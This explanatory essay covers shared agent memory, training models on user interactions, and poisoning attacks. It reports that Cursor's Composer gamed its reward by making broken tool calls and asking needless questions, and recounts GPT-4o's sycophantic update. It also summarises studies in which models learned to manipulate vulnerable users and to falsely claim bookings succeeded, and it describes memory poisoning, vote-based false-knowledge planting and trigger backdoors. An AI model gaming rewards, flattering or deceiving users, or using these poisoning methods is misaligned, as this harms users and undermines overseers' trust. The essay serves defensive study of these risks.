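The researchers then tried cleaning each interaction before storing it. GPT-4o rewrote the record to keep the task, facts and solution steps, and to remove personal preferences, local definitions and formatting. If it could not safely separate the two kinds of content, the system stored nothing. The table shows the share of contaminated runs before and after this change.

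| Type of contamination | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All types | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked in Slack because the instruction existed only as text. EHRAgent's memory also contained the code that answered the earlier question, which cleaning didn't change. For example, one user wanted the size of the change in a patient's respiration, without a plus or minus sign, so the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaned note no longer mentioned this preference, but the next person to ask about the change got 26 instead of −1.

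That code was a poor answer even to the first question, because the range of all readings is not generally the size of the change between the first and the last. A shared memory can therefore spread ordinary programming errors as well as local rules. Cleaning only the text can also remove the phrase that would have shown a careful reader why the code was written that way.

Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between the databases to how much the agent copied from stored code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of the questions require combining at least three of them. This makes new code harder to write, so the agent relied more on the stored code and kept its rounding or date format.

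They also argue that procedural rules are the hardest to remove because they shape the whole program, whereas a rounding rule may be a single command. This fits some of their cases better than others. In their example of procedural contamination, the rule about counting each patient once is a single expression, COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id), which a checking program could find. The samples are also small. MIMIC-III had 27 runs (three procedural instructions, three tasks each and three repetitions), so the fall from 44% to 41% was a difference of one run.

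Users could not have recognised many of these errors without checking the records. On eICU, 71% of runs failed before cleaning, and 98% of those failures were confident wrong answers, which is about 69% of all runs. In the other 2% of failures, the agent gave no answer, so the user would at least know to try again. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures, probably because changes to more complicated code are more likely to break it.

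### How common such errors may be in practice

These percentages do not show how often contamination happens in a real team, because the researchers designed the instructions to cause errors and chose later tasks on related subjects. In the hospital tests, the memory contained only five notes, four from the start and the misleading one under test. The agent retrieved four notes for every question, so a random choice would have included the misleading note 80% of the time.

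The experiment therefore mostly measures what happens once a misleading note has reached the model. Suppose such a note reaches 2% of a team's requests and causes wrong answers in 60% of those. The note would then cause wrong answers in 1.2% of all the team's requests, or 120 in 10,000. That is much lower than 60%, but it could still be serious in a hospital.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, which may more often detect that a colleague's instruction does not apply, or write their own code instead of copying. But if the memory keeps a rule without the reason for it, even a better model may be unable to tell that the rule applied only in its original context.

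### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can use the same route on purpose. Yang and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this. In MINJA, the attacker sends only ordinary queries, but these leave records in shared memory that mislead the agent when it later serves someone else. MURMUR, whose simulated workspace Yang and colleagues reused for their Slack tests, showed that one person's messages could influence over time how a shared agent treated other members of the group.

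Attackers and careless colleagues require partly different defences. A filter that looks for malicious commands may stop an attacker, but it isn't designed to catch a colleague's request to round costs to the nearest dollar. Cleaning the notes might remove that request, but an attacker can rephrase until something gets through. The software should also take a note's author and scope from its own records, because an attacker could write in the note that it applies to everyone.

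Open editing makes both problems easier to cause and to fix. For example, if everyone in a Slack channel can correct Claude's notes, anyone can also add a bad entry, but colleagues can see it and change it back.

### Labels, scope limits and checks before reuse

Yang and colleagues suggest labelling stored items with the user, task and scope they came from. After a mistake or an attack, the team can use these labels to find the faulty note or everything the attacker wrote. Tencent's Team Memory records each item's owner, version, status and usage history. But Kerner found no documented process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, or for deciding between two agents' contradictory notes. A usage history can show which agents read a wrong fact, but someone still has to repair the work those agents based on it.

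Labels also have little effect on the next answer unless the agent uses them. In the "last year" example, the agent may see that the definition came from B and still apply it to C.

Limiting where a note applies prevents some errors. One test instruction was for the agent to double the contracted cost for a billing summary. If the billing department had its own notes, this rule would not affect a doctor on a ward, but it could still give the wrong figure to a billing clerk who wants the original one. The same clerk may also need doubled costs for one document and not for another, so notes have to be limited by task as well as by team. But a note with a narrower limit will save work less often.

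Before reusing a note, the agent can also check whether the original conditions still hold. It could ask C which meaning of "last year" to use, though people would tire of answering such questions often. A less disruptive option is to state the assumption in the answer, such as "2 patients, counting the past 12 months". C may still get the wrong number, but can now see why. A model could also check without asking anyone, but this takes extra computation, and the model may repeat the misjudgement it is supposed to catch.

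For stored code, Yang and colleagues propose keeping a cleaned description of the task and writing a new program each time. This would avoid most inherited rules but give up part of the benefit of memory. The loss would probably be greatest on databases like MIMIC-III, where the agent copied code because writing it from scratch was difficult.

*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) leaves more of the choice to people. Its shared workspaces contain task descriptions, settings and generated code, but never conversations. The contamination results suggest that leaving out conversations does not prevent contamination if the code stays. However, a workspace affects a colleague's session only after they open it, so they know where the rules come from. Viewers can add their own data but cannot change the original, which also limits the damage a careless or malicious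 user can do.

Removing every local convention from a shared memory would go too far for most teams. Anthropic invites people in a Slack channel to save the instruction that reports should go out as tables, but a strict cleaner would delete it as a formatting preference. Yang and colleagues measured how many errors their cleaner prevented, but not how much useful knowledge it removed. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared-memory agents in 91 long conversations among several people, with 2,218 hidden checks of whether the agents helped authorised users, withheld information from others and forgot what users had asked them to delete. These three aims consistently conflicted across the systems it tested.

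*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that access rules don't determine which notes should become shared and lasting. A sensible default is to keep new notes personal and have someone review them before the team relies on them, as Tencent does with Skills. A reviewer outside the billing department would probably question a rule that doubles every cost, but only if they read the code as well as the description. The notes also need later reviews, because a rule that is correct when the team adopts it can be wrong a month later. Anthropic suggests reviewing a channel's notes every week.

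## Training one model on everyone's interactions

In learning from use, the provider trains the model on its users' conversations. This can improve the assistant for millions of people at once. But while a team can read its shared notes and delete a bad one, nobody can read the model's weights to find what a particular user contributed.

### From a conversation to a new version

Before training on a conversation, the provider checks whether the account type and the user's settings allow it, then filters the text. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and uses automated tools to remove or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions steps to reduce personal information before training. Neither company promises to remove all sensitive or personal information. Names in the text, such as a landlord's name in a letter of complaint, remain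 after a chat is separated from the account unless the filter recognises them.

Next, the provider turns the conversation into either an example of a good answer or a reward signal, both of which can guide training. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers assess some of Gemini's responses and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. A reward signal is a number that the provider calculates from users' behaviour or ratings. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that answers with higher rewards become more likely.

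After the update, the provider tests the new weights and, if the results are good enough, installs them for everyone.

Providers differ in how often they train a model on users' interactions. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) notes that most providers of language models train on a fixed collection of data and release a new model every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release one several times a day. A long cycle gives people time to examine the data and the model. With a short one, the provider can respond to users the same day but has to rely mostly on automatic tests.

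### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use by default

All three companies can train on consumer chats unless the user's settings prevent it, but they exclude business data unless the customer agrees. Anthropic describes its policies on two pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for consumer accounts and one for commercial products. Google turns on Gemini's activity setting by default for users aged 18 or over.

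| Provider | Consumer chats | Business data | If the user sends feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train models unless the user opts out | Not used unless the organisation opts in | May use the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | May train models if the user's setting allows it | Not used unless the customer agrees | May use the whole conversation |
| Google | Train models while "Keep Activity" is on | Not used without permission | May use the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |

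Anthropic's rule on training with consumer data is the hardest to classify as opt-in or opt-out. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) presents it as a choice that new users make when they sign up and that existing users had to make by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allows training unless the user disables it.

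Google promises Workspace business customers not to use their content to train models outside their organisation without permission. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* makes a similar commitment to companies that build on Google's models.

Someone who has turned training off may still submit a whole medical conversation without realizing it, by pressing thumbs-down on a wrong answer about a medicine. An employee can do the same with a confidential work chat, so Anthropic lets owners of a business account disable the feedback button for their members.

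Changing a setting affects only future training. OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations, and Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of later training. For a single sensitive question, a user can use a temporary or incognito chat, which all three companies exclude from ordinary model training.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, works inside the company's editor, so Cursor can observe what programmers do after each answer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company uses these reactions for reinforcement learning. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. A simulation can copy a computer quite accurately, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to copy. Cursor doesn't need to simulate that person when it trains on real use.

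Each cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and produces a new version, called a checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs its tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for abilities that have become significantly worse.
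5. If the results are good, Cursor installs the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which the editor chooses a model for the user.

The cycle takes about five hours. This speed keeps the training data "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the version of the model being trained or a nearly identical one. Feedback on an older version may be about mistakes the current one no longer makes, and repeated training on it can strengthen a habit past the point where it helps. Users' responses are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of them to make progress.

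Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and it gave no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If 20 in 100 answers drew a dissatisfied reply before and the fall is relative, about 19.4 would afterwards. Few programmers would notice that difference, although across many users it would mean far fewer dissatisfied replies in total.

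### Two faults in the reward

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a format that the software can carry out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward.

Training would favour broken calls on tasks the model is likely to fail. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and a broken call counts as 0 because the example is discarded. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Cursor fixed the fault by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, attempting the task is always at least as good.

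The second fault was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful because a programmer's request can be ambiguous, but the reward function never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

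Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes such faults easier to catch than simulation does. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and will object when they don't get it. This argument is partly convincing, but Cursor caught the second fault by watching the rate of edits, and in the meantime its customers were answering needless questions. Users also can't object to faults they don't notice. A programmer may keep an edit for months before finding its security hole, and the edit looks like a success until then.

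Training on rewards can also carry content from one user to another. Rewarding an edit makes the model more likely to produce the same words in similar situations. If many accepted edits contain the name of a company's unreleased product, the model could become more likely to suggest that name to someone else. Cursor's tests for lost abilities might not detect this.

### The case for learning after deployment

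*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for agents as using experience to update stored information, the weights, or both. Behdin and colleagues argue more broadly for systems that never stop learning after release. They criticise what they call "train-then-fix", in which developers freeze a system, wait until its performance becomes unacceptable, then retrain it.

Their argument applies to "measurable deployment", where a system still receives a usable reward after release and its surroundings are too complex for any fixed version to handle perfectly. They give four reasons why those surroundings change. The system changes them, as when a recommendation service alters its users' tastes. Outside conditions change, as when a programming library gets a new version. The goals can change, perhaps because of a new law. And users bring situations that never appeared in training.

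One example is Cursor Tab, Cursor's older code-completion system, which handles over 400 million requests a day and is updated every 1.5 to 2 hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions than before, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to reject. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Neither result shows how much of the gain the companies could have achieved by retraining once a month.

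Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is already a form of adaptation, but argue that it leaves people to decide when and how the system changes, which limits the system to what those people know. For an assistant that serves strangers, that decision is also a safeguard, because it gives the provider a chance to stop one user's data from affecting everyone else. In a five-hour cycle, the provider has to rely mostly on automatic tests to do this.

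Another objection is that developers can test a fixed system more thoroughly. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed system can become unsafe as the world changes around it, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version for emergencies. Lyft tested its system by repeatedly switching between the old and new methods before introducing the new one worldwide. This reply is strongest where success is easy to measure. A completed ride is a fairly clear success, but a user's satisfaction with medical advice is weak evidence that the advice was right. Their position also requires a reward that developers can trust, and Cursor's reward for Composer had at least two faults.

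An assistant with fixed weights can also adapt to some changes by reading new documentation or notes from its memory. *Learning on the Job*, whose agent improved this way, points out that every weight update needs training equipment, risks damaging old abilities and requires a new round of safety tests.

### What a model can learn from follow-up messages

Most users never press a feedback button, but many tell the assistant what was wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users retried a request with a correction or other feedback in 26.5% of their messages and expressed satisfaction in only 1.25%.

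Jin and colleagues used such messages in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote its original answer using the user's reply, and training made the model more likely to produce the rewrite than the original. In the second, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a separate model scored them against a short profile of the user drawn from past conversations. Training then favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

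Among 5,000 WildChat users, 49.9% preferred long, informative answers and 36.0% preferred short ones, so a model that wrote in one average style for everyone would disappoint many of them. The model sees each user's profile both in training and in use, so it can learn to write differently for different people. Each person's profile can stay in that person's own sessions.

The first method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but with simulated users. These users pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong without correcting it. The second method achieved a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges answers against those of a reference model. Jin and colleagues also found it essential to filter poor examples out of the raw conversations.

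Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train without a separate reward model. Their software shows the model its own earlier answer, once with the user's next message and once without, and gives each token *yᵢ* the score

*Aᵢ* = log [ π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ].

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message, *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before the token, and π is the probability the model gives to the token. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

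In one of their examples, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the assistant adds an explanation, and the user complains. Suppose the model gives the first word of the explanation a probability of 0.5 without the complaint in its context and 0.05 with it. The word's score is log(0.05 / 0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and the model learns almost nothing.

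The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures, with its AlpacaEval score rising from 49.3 to 51.9. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B improved less, and its score on the difficult questions fell slightly.

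These losses matter in a shared model because people who mostly wanted better-written text could have made the assistant slightly worse for programmers who took no part in those conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

### Writing the lesson down before training

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a readable step between collecting experience and updating the weights. The model first goes through records of its past attempts and writes down general lessons. It is then trained to give answers similar to those of a teacher, which is a copy of the model with the lessons in its context window, without seeing the lessons itself. This training method comes from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye,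 Dong and colleagues, 2026). The improved model goes back into use and produces new records for the next round.

The researchers tested the method on two text-based puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 7.5% of the puzzles at first. After one round of training on its lessons, it solved 21.4%, compared with 7.8% after training on the raw records. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid with holes in it, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved from 7.3% to 31.1% when trained on its own lessons. With lessons from a larger model, it reached only 22.7%, perhaps because they described strategies that the small model couldn't carry out.

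A provider with many users could have the written lessons checked before training on them. A reviewer could delete "this client always pays late" and keep "check the date format before importing a table". General lessons also worked better than raw records, which is encouraging because they usually reveal less about individuals. But the games contained no private information, and a 3 × 3 grid is much simpler than office work. A model that summarises real work might record one company's rule as a general lesson, as happened with the shared hospital memory.

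### Forgetting

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so an update that makes it better at one can make it worse at another. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. The choice of training data affects how much a model loses. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the answers in the old conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Users had often complained about those answers, many of which came from weaker models.

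Dong and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a model the same lessons. When the model practised on its own answers, it kept nearly all of its ability to follow unrelated instructions, whereas copying the teacher's answers steadily reduced that ability and taught it the game less well. Practising on its own answers probably requires smaller changes, since training corrects what the model already does.

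Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, measured forgetting during continual training. Their model had to obey a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it out of them. They divided 100 such scenarios into five groups and trained on one group after another. If *M*(*j*, *k*) is the success rate on group *k* after training on group *j*, then

forgetting = the average, over groups 1 to 4, of [the highest *M*(*j*, *k*) for *j* ≥ *k*, minus *M*(5, *k*)].

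For example, if the model's success rate on the first group reached 70% and ended at 64%, its forgetting on that group was six percentage points.

With the best training method, forgetting lowered results by 4.2 points on average, compared with 8.9 for a model with fixed weights that received earlier examples in its context window. After all five groups, the trained model succeeded in 75.2% of cases and the model with examples in 24.1%. By then the trained model had been trained on all these scenarios, so its results on groups it had not yet reached are a fairer measure of what it learned. On those groups, it averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for the model with examples.

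Weight updates can therefore teach some skills better than examples in the context window can. But this experiment measured forgetting only within one kind of task, so a provider would have to test separately whether the same update harmed other abilities, such as French or arithmetic.

### Why a shared update is hard to take back

A training update slightly changes billions of numbers in the model, each of which affects answers on unrelated subjects. The provider can learn what the update did only by testing the model, and may not think of the right test.

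Model weights also don't carry access permissions for each piece of information. A shared memory can withhold a note about next year's profit margins from a market researcher, but if the model has learned those margins in training, there is no separate note to withhold.

The provider can reverse a whole update by reinstalling the previous version, but this also removes what the model has learned from everyone else since that version. With a new version every five hours, the provider may have built 33 more versions on a faulty one if it takes a week to discover the fault. To remove exactly one person's contribution, the provider would have to retrain the model without that person's data. Even then, other people's later messages would include reactions to answers from the faulty versions. Anthropic warns users that their rights over data in its training sets are limited and that acting on their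 requests can be complex.

### Separate adapters for users or organisations

Instead of changing the shared weights, a provider can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one user or organisation. In the common method LoRA, the software keeps a large table of weights *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin tables:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Fallah and colleagues trained such an adapter while the model was in use and loaded each update into the running system. They used one processor for training and another for answering.

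An adapter trained only on user A's conversations and used only for A doesn't affect the answers user B gets, so it keeps users as separate as personal memory does. An organisation's adapter can spread knowledge among colleagues without giving it to competitors.

| | One shared update | Adapter for each organisation | Adapter for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from a correction | Everyone | Colleagues | The person who made it |
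| Who can receive a wrong or private lesson | Everyone | Colleagues | The same person |
| Experience to learn from | All permitted conversations | One organisation's | One person's |
| How to undo the training | Return to an earlier version for everyone | Delete the organisation's adapter | Delete the user's adapter |

A model may be able to learn a person's preferred style from that person's conversations alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on conversations with a simulated user who liked short, casual explanations. A judge given this preference chose the trained model's answers over the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preference flipped, the model soon adapted. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

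The assistant would probably learn more slowly from real users. The simulated user had one consistent preference and kept giving feedback, and the same model simulated the user and judged the results. If a real person gives feedback in 26.5% of messages, as in WildChat, 50 pieces of feedback take about 190 messages. A written profile in the context window worked nearly as well as training. Such a profile, which the user can read and correct, may be better for tone and length, while an adapter makes more sense for skills that are hard to describe.

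A provider with thousands of adapters may want to compress them into a shared set. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) did this with 500 public adapters, adding 50 at a time. Performance on most of the tasks it tracked stayed at 90–99% of the original. But on nine tasks of an unfamiliar kind, the shared set averaged 55.89 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 73.75 for separate adapters. If the adapters came from different customers, combining them would also end the separation between them.

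Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may differ from everyone else's. If Cursor built these versions as adapters, they would be hard to combine with frequent updates to the shared model. An adapter fits the model it was trained with, so after each update Cursor might have to retest every customer's adapter and retrain some of them.

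## How a few users can change the assistant for everyone

A provider that trains one shared model on its users' ratings has to combine the views of people who want different things, and the simplest way is to average them. Suppose the assistant sometimes flatters people. If 2% of users reward the flattery at +10, and the other 98% mildly dislike it and rate it −0.1, the average is

0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (−0.1) = 0.2 − 0.098 = +0.102.

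The average is positive, so training makes flattery more likely for everyone, although 98 out of 100 users want less of it. If the provider caps each rating at ±1, the average falls to 0.02 × 1 − 0.098 = −0.078, and training makes flattery less likely. Without the cap, training makes flattery more likely once about 1% of users love it this much. The cap raises that threshold to about 9%.

Rewards based on behaviour can be this uneven, though a single thumbs-up is unlikely to count as +10. If the reward rises with the length of a conversation, a few people who chat all night can outweigh many others. Users can also rate as many answers as they like. If the 2% each send ten ratings of +1 and everyone else sends one of −0.1, the total for 100 users is 20 − 9.8 = +10.2. Capping single ratings makes no difference here, so the provider has to cap each user's total.

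### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when user ratings gained influence over ChatGPT. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

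OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal made from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a flattering answer scores −1 on the main signal and +2 on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for ratings, the total is −0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the total is +0.2, so training favours flattery even though neither score has changed. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update similarly combined to weaken the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

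The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's early assessment was that all of them may have contributed, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. The ratings may also have come from many users who each liked slightly more agreeable answers, rather than from a small group with extreme tastes.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave good results. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both relied on users' approval as a sign of quality.

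OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to reinstall the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People used the faulty model for about four days. The product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

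OpenAI then decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if A/B tests looked good, and began adding tests for sycophancy. Sycophancy also persists in other companies' models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models that had only had their initial training on large amounts of text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training dropped answers in this way. That further training includes imitating good answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not show that ratings specifically are the cause.

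### When the model can tell who will reward it

The cap in the flattery example works only if the model treats all users alike. If it learns to flatter only the 2% who enjoy it, they still rate the flattery +1, while the other 98% never see it and so contribute 0. The average is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = +0.02, so training strengthens the behaviour despite the cap.

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to give harmful encouragement to the few users who reward it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded the model for encouraging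 the harmful choice. The model learned to recognise this group from background information in the conversation and encouraged the harmful choice only for them. It did so even when the background did not describe those users as gullible.

In another setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user could not see. Users rated it badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This problem can arise without a vulnerable minority, because even sensible users cannot mark down a lie they don't recognize.

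The researchers tried to fix this by mixing in examples of safe behaviour, but even when these made up 75% of the training data, they barely reduced the harmful advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users, because they did not simulate the users it had learned to exploit.

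Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. Later evidence makes it more plausible that real users reward it too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average.

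Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300, which is still more than 3,000 in every million. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and they did not train a model on these ratings. But they found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier one, so a provider cannot assume that its other reward signals will always correct the ratings.

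Giving each user a separate adapter stops one user's bad ratings from affecting other people, but Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to get worse if each user's model is trained on that user's own feedback.

### Votes that plant false knowledge

Some users may try to change the model on purpose. Microsoft's chatbot Tay may be an early example. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 16 hours, after users got it to post racist messages. Many of those messages are weak evidence that Tay learned from users, because it was only repeating their words on request, but it also wrote some offensive replies of its own.

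*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary users could plant false information in a model through training. The attacker can write prompts and vote on answers, but cannot write the answers or access the training system. The researchers created records of such a user voting for false statements among the model's own answers, mixed them with ordinary feedback, and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the result.

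In one test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and were about an animal that doesn't exist. Before this training, the model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterward, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version left the model with almost no preference between the two statements.

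The model's answers to open questions were harder to change. After this amount of training, it still answered correctly when simply asked what the animal was. In a preliminary test with 5,000 attacker examples out of 10,000, it gave the false description 16% of the time. The attack worked better on code. With 200 attacker examples, 60% of the model's programs left out a security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does occasionally than to teach it a claim that contradicts what it has already learned.

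They also planted a false headline about the stock market. The model chose the false version 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training on 100 attacker examples and 10,000 ordinary ones. Most ordinary feedback has nothing to do with the false headline, so it does not count against the attacker's votes. In the averaging example, a large majority could outvote 2% of users once the provider capped the ratings, because everyone had rated the same behaviour. Hillel and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the number of attacker examples mattered more than their share of the data.

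These results do not show that an attacker could do the same to ChatGPT or Claude. The models were small, and commercial providers may have safeguards that the researchers could not test. The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, another common method, the figure for multiple-choice questions about the invented animal was only 11%.

### Whether screening is enough

A provider can remove suspicious examples from its data before training. But the filter may have to be very thorough if a few bad examples are enough to change the assistant.

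Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch and hid documents in the training text that taught the models to write gibberish after the trigger. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked in every size of model, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, but it did not work with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

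If an attacker submits 2,500 malicious documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. Collecting more data from honest users does not necessarily make a provider safer, and it makes the malicious documents harder to find.

The attacker in this setting could write entire documents, whereas a user who votes on answers can only choose among those the model wrote. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a text model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They also used fine-tuning, a later stage of training with fewer examples, to teach a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from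 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Screening is harder still if the examples look harmless and cause harm only in combination. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model always to answer in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained only on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

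In the 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the hidden German instruction. The ordinary lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. The researchers describe this with a simple formula for *L*, the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*𝒸)].

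*n*ₚ and *n*𝒸 are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task or to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives *L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to about 76%.

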